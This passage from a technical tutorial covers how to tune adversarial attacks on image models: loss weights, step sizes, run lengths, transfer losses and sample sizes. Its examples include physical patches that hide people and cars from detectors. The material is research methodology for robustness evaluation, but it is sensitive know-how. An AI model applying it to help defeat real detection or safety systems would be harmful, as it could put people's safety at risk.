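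A shared weight of 400 is large enough for both inputs. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and both attacks start from $d = 0$. On the first input, the initial slope is −400, so one step takes the attack to $d = 4$, four times the distortion it needs. The penalty is now zero, and each further step shrinks $d$ by 2%, so $d$ takes about 68 more steps to fall to roughly 1. On the second input, the initial slope is only −40, so $d$ rises slowly and the attack first succeeds at step 35.

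A run of 20 steps would give a distortion of about 2.7 for the first input and fail on the second. A researcher would want to lower $c$ after seeing the first result and raise it after seeing the second, although a longer run with the same $c$ would have given almost the right result for both inputs. The table gives the smallest successful $d$ under four settings.

| $c$ | Learning rate | Steps | $g = 1$ (least possible: 1) | $g = 0.1$ (least possible: 10) |
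|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.01 | 20 | 2.7 | fails |
| 400 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.13 | 11.1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | fails |

With learning rate $\eta$ and $n$ steps, the smallest weight that succeeds is

$$c = \frac{2}{g^2\,\big(1 - (1-2\eta)^n\big)}.$$

An attack limited to 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 needs a loss weight about three times that of an unlimited run, or 602 for the second input. At a rate of 0.1, 20 steps need a weight of only 202, but the attack jumps back and forth across the boundary, so the distortions end up larger than after 100 steps at the lower rate. The experimenter therefore has to tune the weight, the learning rate and the run length together.

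Real networks show the same dependence. Rony and colleagues searched a grid of learning rates and weights for the 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, once as a single run and once as four rounds of 25 steps with different weights. Splitting the run raised the best learning rate on handwritten digits from 0.1 to 0.5, and the best starting weight on ImageNet from 1 to 10. On CIFAR-10 neither changed. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) sets the learning rate to $0.01/c$ for every $c$ it tries, and calls this critical for finding adversarial images. In the toy attack, that rule would make the first step equally long for every weight. The 2017 paper used Adam, which already rescales gradients, so the toy arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly, but its result is still a reason to avoid sweeping $c$ at one fixed learning rate.

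The toy inputs need weights that differ by a factor of 100. For real handwritten digits, Rony and colleagues found that the best $c$ ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. They also found that adversarially trained models often needed higher values than ordinary ones. In a run of reasonable length, no single weight can suit inputs that differ this much.

### Searching for the weight on each input

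In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner search for a separate $c$ for each image and recommend the smallest one that succeeds. With a large $c$, the first steps greedily follow whichever direction lowers the misclassification loss fastest, regardless of distortion, and the attack may end at a poor solution. In the toy attack, a long enough run undoes this overshoot, but in a real network the attack may have landed near the wrong part of the boundary. The rule is a good approximation, giving a distortion within 5% of that at the best $c$ for 70% of attacks and within 30% for 98%.

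*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) prints a common version of the search:

1. Start with $c = 0.001$, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound so high that it has no effect.
2. Run the whole attack with this $c$.
3. If it fails, raise the lower bound to $c$. If no value has worked so far, multiply $c$ by ten; otherwise try the midpoint of the two bounds.
4. If it succeeds, lower the upper bound to $c$ and try the midpoint.
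5. After nine rounds, return the best adversarial image from any of them.

On the first toy input, with long runs, the search fails at weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and succeeds at 10. It then succeeds at 5.5, 3.25 and 2.125 and fails at 1.56. The smallest successful weight is about 6% above the true threshold of 2. On the second input, the first six rounds fail and the last three succeed at 1,000, 550 and 325, so the search ends more than 60% above the threshold of 200. When an input needs a large weight, the search uses most of its rounds to find the right order of magnitude. If many images behave this way, raising the starting value takes less computation than adding rounds.

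With rounds of only 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the search on the first input would settle at $c = 6.06$. It would get a distortion of about 1.01, because the larger weight makes up for the missing steps. That value of $c$ is specific to 20-step runs, so an experimenter shouldn't reuse it in longer ones.

The search takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 steps per attack. They noted that Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so most of those steps were needed only in a small minority of cases. Rony and colleagues ran nine rounds with early stopping on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and needed more than 35 hours. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* mentions fixing $c$ as a way to speed up the attack, but this brings back the problem of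 the shared weight. For their attacks under other distance measures, Carlini and Wagner used a simpler method, starting with a very low $c$ and doubling it until the attack succeeded. If every larger value also works, the resulting $c$ is at most twice the smallest successful value.

Even with a search over $c$, the other hyperparameters still need tuning. Pintor and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine rounds of 250 steps and chose the starting $c$ and the learning rate either separately for each image or once for the whole dataset. On three CIFAR-10 models, using the same settings for every image raised the median distortion by 28%, 35% and 9%. Part of that increase arises because per-image tuning keeps the best of 10 to 16 runs. But in the same comparison, the median distortion rose by only 0% to 5% for an attack that Rony and colleagues designed to work without a loss weight.

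### Replacing the weight with a limit

If the threat model already limits one quantity, it is simplest to enforce that limit directly and drop the weight, as projected gradient descent does with $\varepsilon$. A penalty weight doesn't encode a limit, so, as *Position* argues, a badly chosen coefficient means solving the wrong problem. In the toy attack, the threshold $2/g^2$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem "make $d^2$ as small as possible while still succeeding". It is the rate at which the smallest possible $d^2$ would rise if success became slightly harder. Binary search over $c$ is a slow way to estimate this multiplier for each input.

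An attacker can easily enforce a limit on the size of the change by shrinking any change that is too large. Guaranteeing misclassification is harder, because nobody has a simple formula for moving an image to the nearest point that the model misclassifies. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), the attack in the 2018 paper by Rony and colleagues, avoids this problem by adjusting the permitted size during the run, much as the fast minimum-norm attack in the previous section does. DDN lowers the permitted Euclidean size by 5% after a success and raises it by 5% after a failure, then rescales the change to exactly that size.

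With 100 steps, DDN reached a median distortion of 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.40 for the nine-round Carlini–Wagner search, and took under ten minutes for the 1,000 images. On handwritten digits it did slightly worse, at 1.45 compared with 1.41. DDN's advantage was greater on harder tasks. When the target was the least likely class on ImageNet, DDN succeeded on 99.5% of images in 100 steps, compared with 66.2% for the tuned 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack with a fixed weight.

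DDN has no loss weight, but the run length still matters. If the change started at a size of 1 and grew by 5% a step, DDN would need 48 steps to reach the distortion of 10 that the second toy input requires, so a 20-step run would still fail. Rony and colleagues chose 5% for a 100-step run so that the attack could shrink the change to the smallest that an 8-bit image can hold. A much shorter run would need a larger percentage.

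The later fast minimum-norm attack extends DDN to other distance measures. Pintor and colleagues also made two changes that affect tuning. Until the attack first succeeds, it sets the limit by estimating the distance to the boundary from the current loss and gradient, instead of growing the limit by a fixed percentage. It also shrinks its adjustments over the run, so that it settles near the boundary. For the second toy input, the estimate would set the limit to 10 at once, because the toy loss is linear up to the point of success. Real losses are curved, so the attack has to keep correcting the estimate.

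Both methods need to rescale or project a change under the chosen distance. This can be difficult for perceptual distances, which try to match what people notice. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) therefore keeps the penalty but updates its weight at every step. The weight rises while the image fails to fool the model and falls once it succeeds. The raw updates fluctuate, so the attack averages each new value with earlier ones. On one handwritten digit, this lowered the final distortion from 2.13 to 1.71. If ten steps pass without a success or a clear improvement, the attack also makes the penalty steeper by a factor of 1.2.

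The user still has to choose two hyperparameters. The amount of averaging is set at 0.5 for 100 steps and 0.9 for 1,000, and a tenth of the expected distortion usually works as the length of the first step. On four handwritten-digit models, the resulting attack, ALMA, succeeded on every image with 1,000 steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searched over $c$ in nine rounds of 1,000 steps, averaged a 40.19% success rate because it almost always failed on one of the models. Ten times as many steps raised the average only to 40.20%.

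A search that fixes the loss weight within each round can still outperform ALMA. Under LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal features of a neural network, a Carlini–Wagner-style search found smaller changes than ALMA on CIFAR-10 (0.0047 against 0.0060), but needed more than six times as much computation. On ImageNet, ALMA found the smaller changes (0.0113 against 0.0207). For a new distance measure, it is worth testing both methods on a few dozen inputs before relying on either.

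### Sweeping a real trade-off

Sometimes neither quantity has a natural limit. A patch that hides a person slightly less often but looks much more like ordinary clothing may be better or worse, depending on its purpose. The weight then expresses a preference, so no search can find its correct value. An experimenter can instead find the best available combinations of the two quantities and publish all of them.

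A combination is Pareto-optimal if no other does better on one measure without doing worse on another. *MOS-Attack* (2025), which optimises several attack losses at once, calls the set of values at these points the Pareto front. To trace it with a weight, researchers should use a logarithmic grid wide enough that one term has almost no effect on the attack at one end and the other has almost no effect at the opposite end. They should re-tune the learning rate at each weight, run the attack until the outcomes stop changing, and plot the success rate against the other outcome on inputs not used for tuning. The plot should include every weight, even those that did badly, so that readers can see how sharply the result depends on the choice.

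A sweep over loss weights can miss good combinations. *Learning to Attack* (2026) relies on the fact that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal point when all the objectives are convex, but losses computed by neural networks generally aren't convex. Suppose three patches have detection and visibility losses of (1, 9), (6, 6) and (9, 1). Neither of the other patches beats the middle one on both losses, but no weight gives the middle one the lowest total, so a sweep would never find it. Minimising detection loss under a series of visibility limits would find it. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) formulates a universal attack both ways, seeking the best balance of strength and visibility in one version and the greatest strength under bounds on each pixel's change in the other.

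Another option is to rank candidates without adding their losses together. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generates 50 candidate images per round, sorts them into successive Pareto fronts and uses the best 30% to guide the next round. This avoids having to tune weights carefully so that no one term dominates, but it requires a search over a population of candidates instead of a single gradient path.

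*UniAda* (2026), an attack that tries to cause both steering and acceleration errors in driving systems, changes its loss weights at every step to balance the gradients of the two objectives. The paper presents this as an alternative to equal weights, which may not reflect each objective's importance, and to a computationally intensive grid search. Balancing suits an attack meant to cause both kinds of error, but it is less suitable for trading off success against visibility, because equal gradients don't determine how much visibility is acceptable.

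Trade-off curves also help show whether a less visible attack is better or simply weaker, which comparisons often confuse. Any attack becomes less visible if the experimenter lowers its perturbation limit. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) checks for this by plotting the whole curve for an attack with and without its modification, then comparing visibility at equal success rates, or success rates at equal visibility. A single pair of numbers at a shared perturbation limit isn't enough to tell the difference.

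### How patch papers report their weights

Thys and colleagues say they determined $\alpha$ and $\beta$ empirically, but their paper gives neither the values nor the range they tried, although it links to the code. They report their choice of detection term in much more detail. The detector still found 26.46% of people when they minimised the objectness score, and 77.58% when they minimised the score for the class "person". Seven years later, *AdvSerial* (2026), an attack on pedestrian detectors, gives its weights as 0.5 for detection, 0.5 for consistency over time and 0.1 for smoothness, and describes them as "empirically set". A reader can use these weights to reproduce the attack but can't tell whether nearby values would have worked as well.

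Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, disclose more. They trained patches to hide cars from an overhead detector, minimising the highest objectness score plus 0.01 times the non-printability score and 2.5 times the total variation. Both weights follow earlier work on physical patches. They kept the non-printability weight fixed because they regarded that term mainly as a way to keep the colours printable, and examined the total variation weight more closely. In preliminary experiments, total variation weights of 1.0 and 2.5 both gave patches that looked less unnatural but remained competitive as attacks, and they judged 2.5 the better compromise. They acknowledge that they didn't vary the two weights together, so their results can't fully show how the terms interact.

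This is a fair account of an ordinary choice. The value 2.5 is a compromise between attack strength and appearance, so a team with a different idea of what looks natural could reasonably choose 1.0. The untested interaction between smoothness and printability also matters. A smoother patch uses different colours, so a printability weight that had little effect at one smoothness setting might matter at another. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) goes further by varying the weights of its three loss terms and plotting the detector's resulting accuracy. It also removes each term in turn and finds that the attack gets weaker every time. Those tests used one detector and one dataset, so the weights may not suit others.

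The weights for printability and smoothness are also hard to choose, because these terms help only once the patch is printed and photographed. In a digital test they mostly restrict the attack, so a sweep scored on digital images will tend to favour weights near zero. Woo and Lee found that even the best position for a patch changed between the two settings. Patches around the car worked best in digital images, but a patch on the roof worked better in physical tests. A digital sweep can still narrow the range of weights before anything is printed, but the final choice should be made by printing patches with several of the remaining weights and photographing them under the same conditions.

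## How short tuning runs mislead

If a patch takes a day to train, a sweep over twenty learning rates takes nearly three weeks on one machine, so experimenters often give each setting a short trial and run only the winner at full length. This works when the settings rank the same after the trial as they would after a full run. But some settings lead early because they make the easy gains first, and then fall behind. Depending on the attack, a short trial can favour a learning rate that is too small or too large, and it can also favour the wrong loss.

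### Too small a rate: noise and uneven curvature

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that tuning on short runs can push the learning rate of neural-network training far too low. They call this short-horizon bias, where the horizon is the number of steps after which the experimenter measures the loss. Their explanation uses a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point seems to move at random from step to step. For an attack that trains a perturbation $\delta$, with the sign chosen so that lower is better for the attacker, the loss at one step would be

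$$\hat L(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i(\delta_i - c_i)^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, or how steeply the bowl rises, and $c_i$ is the apparent position of the lowest point, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The random movement stands in for the random batch of images behind each gradient. If $m_i$ is the mean square of $\delta_i$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ changes it to

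$$(1-\alpha h_i)^2\, m_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2.$$

The first term brings the perturbation closer to the optimum, and the second adds noise. A larger rate usually increases both effects. The expected loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i h_i m_i$, plus a constant that depends only on the noise and is the same for every setting.

Suppose the loss has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01. The attack starts at $(1, 10)$, so each direction contributes 0.5 to the loss, and noise with variance 2 affects only the steep direction. The table gives the expected loss without its constant term of 1.0.

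| Steps in total | Rate 0.05 throughout | Rate 0.5 throughout | Rate 0.5, then 0.05 for the last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | same as 0.05 throughout |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

A 50-step trial favours a rate of 0.05 over 0.5 because the experimenter sees only the total loss (0.51 against 0.63). The smaller rate has almost eliminated the loss in the steep direction (0.03) but has barely reduced it in the shallow one (0.48). The larger rate has reduced the shallow loss much further (0.30), but noise keeps the steep loss at 0.33. Lowering the rate for the last 50 steps of a run removes most of that noise, whereas crossing the shallow direction takes hundreds of steps at any reasonable rate. Over 1,000 steps, starting at 0.5 and finishing at 0.05 leaves about a seventh of the loss that remains after using 0.05 throughout.

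The larger rate, 0.5, is the better choice here only if the experimenter lowers it at the end. Without that decay, it is ahead after 200 steps but behind again after 1,000, so a longer trial at fixed rates would not have shown which rate to choose either.

The effect requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without the noise, the larger rate reaches a loss of 0.30 after 50 steps and the smaller rate 0.48, so the short trial identifies the better rate. With the noise but without the shallow direction, the smaller rate, 0.05, has a loss of 0.03 against 0.33 after 50 steps, and leads by the same margin after 1,000. It stays very slightly ahead even if the larger rate drops to 0.05 for the last 50 steps, so the short trial again identifies the better rate. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, for plain gradient descent, if every direction has the same curvature and the same noise, choosing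 each learning rate to minimise the loss one step ahead is also the best long-run policy. Earlier work had shown the same for a quadratic without noise when both the learning rate and the momentum are chosen this way.

Short-horizon bias is therefore mainly a concern for attacks with random gradients. Universal perturbations trained on random batches are an example, as are patches trained with random positions and lighting. Some per-input attacks also qualify. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe a family of attacks that transform the image at random, for instance by resizing and padding it differently at each step. Ordinary projected gradient descent on a network without random components has no such noise, apart from its random starting point. (Scoring a setting on only a few inputs adds noise too,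 but to the comparison between settings and not to the gradient.)

The bias from short tuning runs can be large. Wu and colleagues compared schedules on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions after 250 steps. Choosing the learning rate and momentum to minimise the loss one step ahead gave a final loss of 63.86, and the best fixed values gave 42.19. A schedule optimised for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, with hardly any early improvement in the steep directions, and then lowered the rate.

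They found the same pattern in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They tuned the starting rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ of the schedule

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

once to minimise the loss after 100 steps and again for longer horizons up to 20,000. The 100-step version chose a $\beta$ more than a hundred times as large as the 20,000-step version did, so its learning rate fell much faster. When they ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, the one tuned on 100 steps ended with a training loss more than a thousand times higher. The difference in classification errors was less drastic, though the network was still badly undertrained. These experiments trained networks with ordinary gradients. A patch attack with signed steps may show a smaller effect or a larger one.

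Tuning on one fixed batch removes the noise but can lead to a learning rate that is too high. Wu and colleagues tested this with a version of their method that adjusts the learning rate during training using a five-step lookahead. The method soon lowered the rate to very small values when each step used a fresh batch, but when all five steps used the same batch, it raised the rate so far that training became unstable. Tuning a patch on one batch with fixed lighting and position could also produce a rate that is too high.

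Short-sighted tuning can still be better than none. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, updated the learning rate and other hyperparameters every ten batches in a single training run. They acknowledge that this risks short-horizon bias, but the method improved results when the hyperparameters started at random values, and it took two to three times as long as an ordinary run. Improving on random values is an easier test than matching a full-length search.

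### Too large a rate: signed steps

In attacks without noise, short tuning runs often err in the other direction and favor a step size that is too large. Suppose an attack with signed steps starts at 0 and has to reach a point 8 units away. With a step size of 3 it visits 3, 6, 9, 6 and 9, so after five steps it is 1 unit from the target. With a step size of 1 it has only reached 5, which is 3 units away, so the larger step size looks better in a five-step trial. After three more steps, the attack with the smaller step size reaches the target exactly, while the other keeps jumping between 6 and 9 and never gets closer than 1 unit.

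An attack with step size $\alpha$ generally needs about $D/\alpha$ steps to cover a distance $D$, and its closest point to the target can still be up to $\alpha/2$ away. A small step size can therefore do worse in a short trial, because the attack doesn't have time to reach the target, but better in a long one, because it can get closer. This happened in the toy attack in the previous section, where the best learning rate for the easier input was 0.1 after 20 steps and 0.01 after 100.

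A shrinking step size avoids having to choose between large and small steps. Two steps of 3 followed by two of 1 reach the target in four steps, sooner than either fixed size could. Auto-PGD also shrinks its step size during the attack.

An attack that takes signed steps on random batches has both problems, and it is hard to predict which will have the larger effect, so the experimenter has to compare short and long runs of it.

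### The wrong loss: targeted transfer attacks

Short runs misled researchers studying transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the experimenter computes an adversarial image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then tests it on another model. Getting any wrong answer from the other model is fairly easy, and success levels off after a few steps, but getting one chosen wrong answer is much harder. Researchers studying this targeted version still kept the customary limit of about 20 steps and concluded that simple attacks hardly work.

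Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran the simple attacks for up to 300 steps and found that the success rate kept rising long after step 20. They also found that a very simple loss, the negative of the target class's raw score, did much better than cross-entropy, and that the gap widened in longer runs.

They explain the difference by the gradients. If $z_t$ is the raw score of the target class and $p_t$ its probability, then

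$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{logit}}}{\partial z_t} = -1.$$

As the attack succeeds on the surrogate, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the cross-entropy gradient shrinks. Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack then does little to push the image further into the target class, although another model may need that extra push before it predicts the same class. With the logit loss, the attack continues to push the image in that direction.

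The size of the gradient can't be the whole explanation, since these attacks take signed steps, which discard it. The two losses also have gradients that point in different directions. Cross-entropy raises the target score relative to each competing class in proportion to that class's current probability, so it concentrates on the closest competitors. The logit loss raises the target score regardless of the competitors' scores.

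Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated the comparison and tested several changes to cross-entropy. One change divided all the raw scores by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 6 in the raw score gives the target a probability of 0.9975. With $T = 5$, the lead must reach 30 to give the same probability, so cross-entropy keeps increasing the lead for longer. Another loss used no probabilities and instead reduced the angle between the image's features inside the network and the target class's weights. The table gives the targeted success rates, in per cent, of images computed on the network ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121. Po+Trip is an earlier loss designed to prevent the fading gradient.

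| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Po+Trip | 27.9 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Logit | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Cross-entropy, $T=2$ | 34.2 | 62.8 | 67.7 |
| Cross-entropy, $T=5$ | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |
| Angle | 38.9 | 72.5 | 77.2 |

At 20 steps, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by only 4.4 points, which might seem too small a gain to justify a new method. At 300 steps, it leads by 29.1 points. $T=2$ is slightly ahead of $T=5$ at 20 steps but 10.1 points behind at 300. The angle loss has the largest lead in the table at 20 steps but not at 300.

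Short runs can also exaggerate a difference. In an easier test, Zhao and colleagues computed images on several surrogates at once, some of them similar to the model under attack. At 20 steps the logit loss led cross-entropy by 57.8% to 51.6%. At 100 steps the two were almost level, at 88.1% and 87.7%. Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 5.2 points at 20 steps and lost to it by 3.3 at 100. An experimenter can't assume that an early gap will grow or that it will shrink. Attacks limited by the number of model queries can also change rank when the query budget changes.

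The 20-step limit saved very little time. Zhao and colleagues found that 100 steps took about one second per image on a single GPU. Meanwhile, other researchers had turned to methods that needed much more computation, such as TTP, which trains a separate image-generating network for each target class. With one surrogate, the 300-step logit attack did slightly worse than TTP on DenseNet-121 (75.9% against 79.6%), but with four surrogates it did better (99.4% against 92.9%).

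The longer runs had shown that the simple attacks were underrated, but trained generators could also improve with a better loss. Weng and colleagues later replaced TTP's training loss with cross-entropy at $T=5$ and raised its average success over five networks, including the surrogate, from 83.1% to 92.0%. Their changes made no clear difference on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, where the logit loss succeeded on 16 of 100 images and cross-entropy with $T=5$ on 15.

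### When more steps reduce success

For transfer attacks, the longest run isn't always the best. The attack optimizes the image to fool the surrogate, and after a while it may exploit peculiarities that other models don't share. Success on the surrogate can then keep rising while success on other models falls, much as a classifier can overfit its training data.

Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) saw this in *LGV* with a new kind of surrogate. They continued training an ordinary ResNet-50 for ten epochs at a high constant learning rate, saved 40 versions of its weights, and used a different version at each step of the attack. After 50 steps, images made on a single network had reached about their peak success rate against all eight target models. Images made on the 40 versions had also peaked against models of the ResNet family, but their success rate was already falling against Inception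 v1 and v3, which have a different design.

Gubri and colleagues used 50 steps throughout, a fair choice that favoured the single-network attack over their own method. Their method still did much better, scoring 58.1% against 10.4% on Inception v1. They chose the number of steps using 2,000 images that were not in the final results. But they used the same eight models both times, so the choice could have suited those models better than an unfamiliar one.

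The usual safeguard of keeping the best result so far doesn't help here, because the attacker can't query the other model and doesn't know when success on it peaked. The experimenter has to treat the number of steps as a hyperparameter and choose it using other images, and preferably other models. If the learning rate is constant, one long run with measurements at several points is enough. If the rate decays, the halfway point of a 300-step run is a poor guide to a complete 150-step run, because the rate has not finished decaying.

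### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to tune at full length, which is practical for many per-input attacks. At Zhao and colleagues' speed, trying 20 settings on 50 images takes about 50 minutes with 300 steps and a little over three minutes with 20 steps. Saving about 45 minutes doesn't justify the risk of choosing the wrong loss. But full-length tuning may take too long for a patch that needs a day to train.

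If trials have to be short, each one should include a complete schedule, so that a high learning rate is lowered before the trial ends. Scaling the schedule in exact proportion may not be enough. In the noisy quadratic above, the best long run spent its last 5% of steps at the lower rate. In a 50-step trial, that is only about the last three steps, which leaves a loss of 0.56, worse than the 0.50 from a constant rate of 0.05. Lowering the rate for the last ten steps gives 0.47, which is better than the constant rate. At a rate of 0.05, each step removes about a tenth of the excess noise, so the decay needs a minimum number of steps however short the trial is.

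Researchers can also add the learning-rate decay after the trial. Wu and colleagues added 50 steps of decay to runs of several lengths, and higher learning rates then did better. In the two-direction example, 50 steps at 0.5 followed by 50 at 0.05 give a loss of 0.32, while 100 steps at 0.05 give 0.48. The trial takes twice as long, but it now leads to the right choice of rate.

For signed steps without noise, it is better to carry over the total distance the attack can travel than the step size. In the example with a target 8 units away, a five-step trial would favour a step size of 1.6, which reaches the target on the last step. An 80-step run can cover the same distance with steps of 0.1 and finish more precisely. The experimenter should still check this starting value against a few larger and smaller ones in the long run.

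Running several of the best settings from a short run to full length protects against moderate errors in the short run's ranking. Weng and colleagues tried eight temperatures between 0.5 and 100. For images computed on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, the best temperature at 300 steps, $T=5$, ranked second at 20 steps. Running all eight for 20 steps and the top two for 300 would have found it in 760 steps per image, instead of the 2,400 needed to run all eight for 300. The settings chosen for full runs should differ from one another, because three neighbouring learning rates will probably all be wrong together. It is worth including the best setting for each loss, along with at least one learning rate well above the leader's and one well below.

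### Checking that short and long runs agree

An experimenter who plans to rely on short trials can first check whether they rank settings in the same order as full-length runs, by running perhaps six to eight settings at both lengths on the tuning set. These settings should span the whole range and include some that look unpromising. A rank correlation then measures how similar the two orderings are, from 1 for identical to −1 for reversed. The experimenter should also calculate how much less successful the short-run winner is at full length than the best full-length setting.

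Even when short and long runs rank settings similarly, the best setting in the short run can be a poor choice for the long one. For the eight temperatures tested by Weng and colleagues, the rank correlation between 20 and 300 steps on DenseNet-121 is 0.64. The worst settings are the same in both rankings, and most of the others are ordered similarly, but $T=2$, the best at 20 steps, is sixth at 300, 10.1 points below the best. On VGG-16, the best temperature at 20 steps is only 0.3 points below the best at 300. The loss from relying on a short trial can therefore depend heavily on the target model, even with the same surrogate and images.

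A 100-step trial would have been long enough in both cases. On DenseNet-121, it ranks the temperatures in the same order as 300 steps, apart from a tie between the two highest. On VGG-16, the setting it selects loses the same 0.3 points. Testing a few intermediate lengths shows how short the trials can safely be.

The test needs several full-length runs, so it saves computation only when many settings or many similar models remain to be tuned. It also has to be repeated whenever the loss, schedule or type of model changes. If the full attack is too long to run even six times, the experimenter can compare how the settings rank at two shorter lengths, such as a twentieth and a fifth of the full run. Different rankings are a clear warning against relying on short runs, but matching rankings are only weak support for them, because a slow setting may overtake the others later.

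### Successive halving

Successive halving automates the choice of which settings get longer runs. It starts many settings on short runs, drops the worse half, runs the rest twice as long, and repeats until one remains. Clarke and colleagues distinguish methods like this, which use information from unfinished runs, from searches that need a complete run for every setting.

Suppose there are 16 settings and a full run takes 800 steps.

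1. Run all 16 for 50 steps and keep the best 8.
2. Continue those to step 100 and keep 4.
3. Continue those to step 200 and keep 2.
4. Continue those to step 400 and keep 1.
5. Continue the last one to step 800.

This takes 2,400 steps, compared with 12,800 for running every setting to the end. The total is this low only if each run can resume where it stopped. If the learning rate is supposed to decay by the end of each run, the remaining settings have to start again with a longer schedule every time, and the total rises to 4,000 steps, which is still less than a third of 12,800.

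If a search drops the worse half of the settings at each checkpoint, the best setting only has to stay in the better half each time, even if it doesn't lead early on. With Weng and colleagues' temperatures on DenseNet-121, halving after 20 steps would have kept $T=2$, 5, 10 and 20. Halving again after 100 steps would have kept 5 and 10, and $T=5$ would have won at 300. The search would have taken 880 steps per image and avoided the 10-point loss from choosing the temperature that led at 20 steps.

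Successive halving fails when it discards a good setting that starts slowly. In the noisy quadratic, a halving round after 50 steps at fixed rates drops the rate of 0.5 and keeps 0.05. In the signed-step example, a round after five steps drops the step size that would have reached the target. Adding more settings doesn't solve this, and adding fast starters makes it worse because they push out the slow ones. The final rounds can't reveal the error because they no longer include the discarded setting.

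The most direct protection is a longer first round. In the schedule above, starting at 100 steps instead of 50 and skipping the first cut raises the total from 2,400 to 2,800 steps. The experimenter can also halve separately within groups, such as one for each loss or range of learning rates, so that every group still has a candidate in the later rounds. Hyperband, an extension of successive halving, runs the procedure several times with different first-round lengths, including one in which a few settings run at full length from the start. A check that takes less compute is to pick one or two of the settings dropped in the first round at random and run them to the end. If one of them beats the winner, the first round was too short.

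## Tuning on few inputs and reporting the best of many settings

Even if every trial runs to full length, an experimenter can choose the wrong setting by testing on too few inputs. A small tuning set makes each measured success rate imprecise. It also tends to make the highest of many measured rates exceed that setting's true rate, because the setting probably came first partly because the chosen inputs happened to favor it.

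### How many inputs a comparison needs

Suppose an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of all inputs of some kind. Its success rate on $n$ random inputs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a setting's true success rate is 50%, measuring it on 50 inputs gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, so about 95% of such measurements fall between 36% and 64%. If another setting's true rate is 60%, and the experimenter tests each setting on a separate sample of 50 inputs, the worse setting scores higher about 13% of the time and ties about 5% of the time.

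To detect a difference between true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

inputs. For 50% and 60%, this comes to about 385. For 50% and 55%, it is about 1,560, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample. A sweep doesn't always need this much certainty, because choosing the worse of two similar settings costs little. But a paper that claims one setting beats another does need it.

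The formula assumes that each setting gets its own inputs. Testing both settings on the same inputs can need far fewer, because an input that both settings break, or that neither breaks, adds no noise to the difference between them. Let $b$ be the share of inputs that only the worse setting breaks, and $c$ the share that only the better one breaks. The true difference is $c - b$, and each input contributes a variance of

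$$(b + c) - (c - b)^2,$$

which replaces the square bracket in the formula above. If the two settings' successes are unrelated, $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.3, which gives 0.49 and the same 385 inputs. If the settings disagree on only 20% of inputs, with $b$ at 0.05 and $c$ at 0.15, the variance is 0.19 and about 150 inputs are enough. The experimenter then runs the attack 300 times in total instead of 770.

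This calculation needs the outcome for every input, because two success rates alone don't show how often the settings produce different outcomes on the same input. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping the result for each request so that others can make paired comparisons.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings that all truly succeed on 50% of inputs, and measures each on a separate sample of 50. The scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the experimenter will pick the highest. If $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score will be about

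$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

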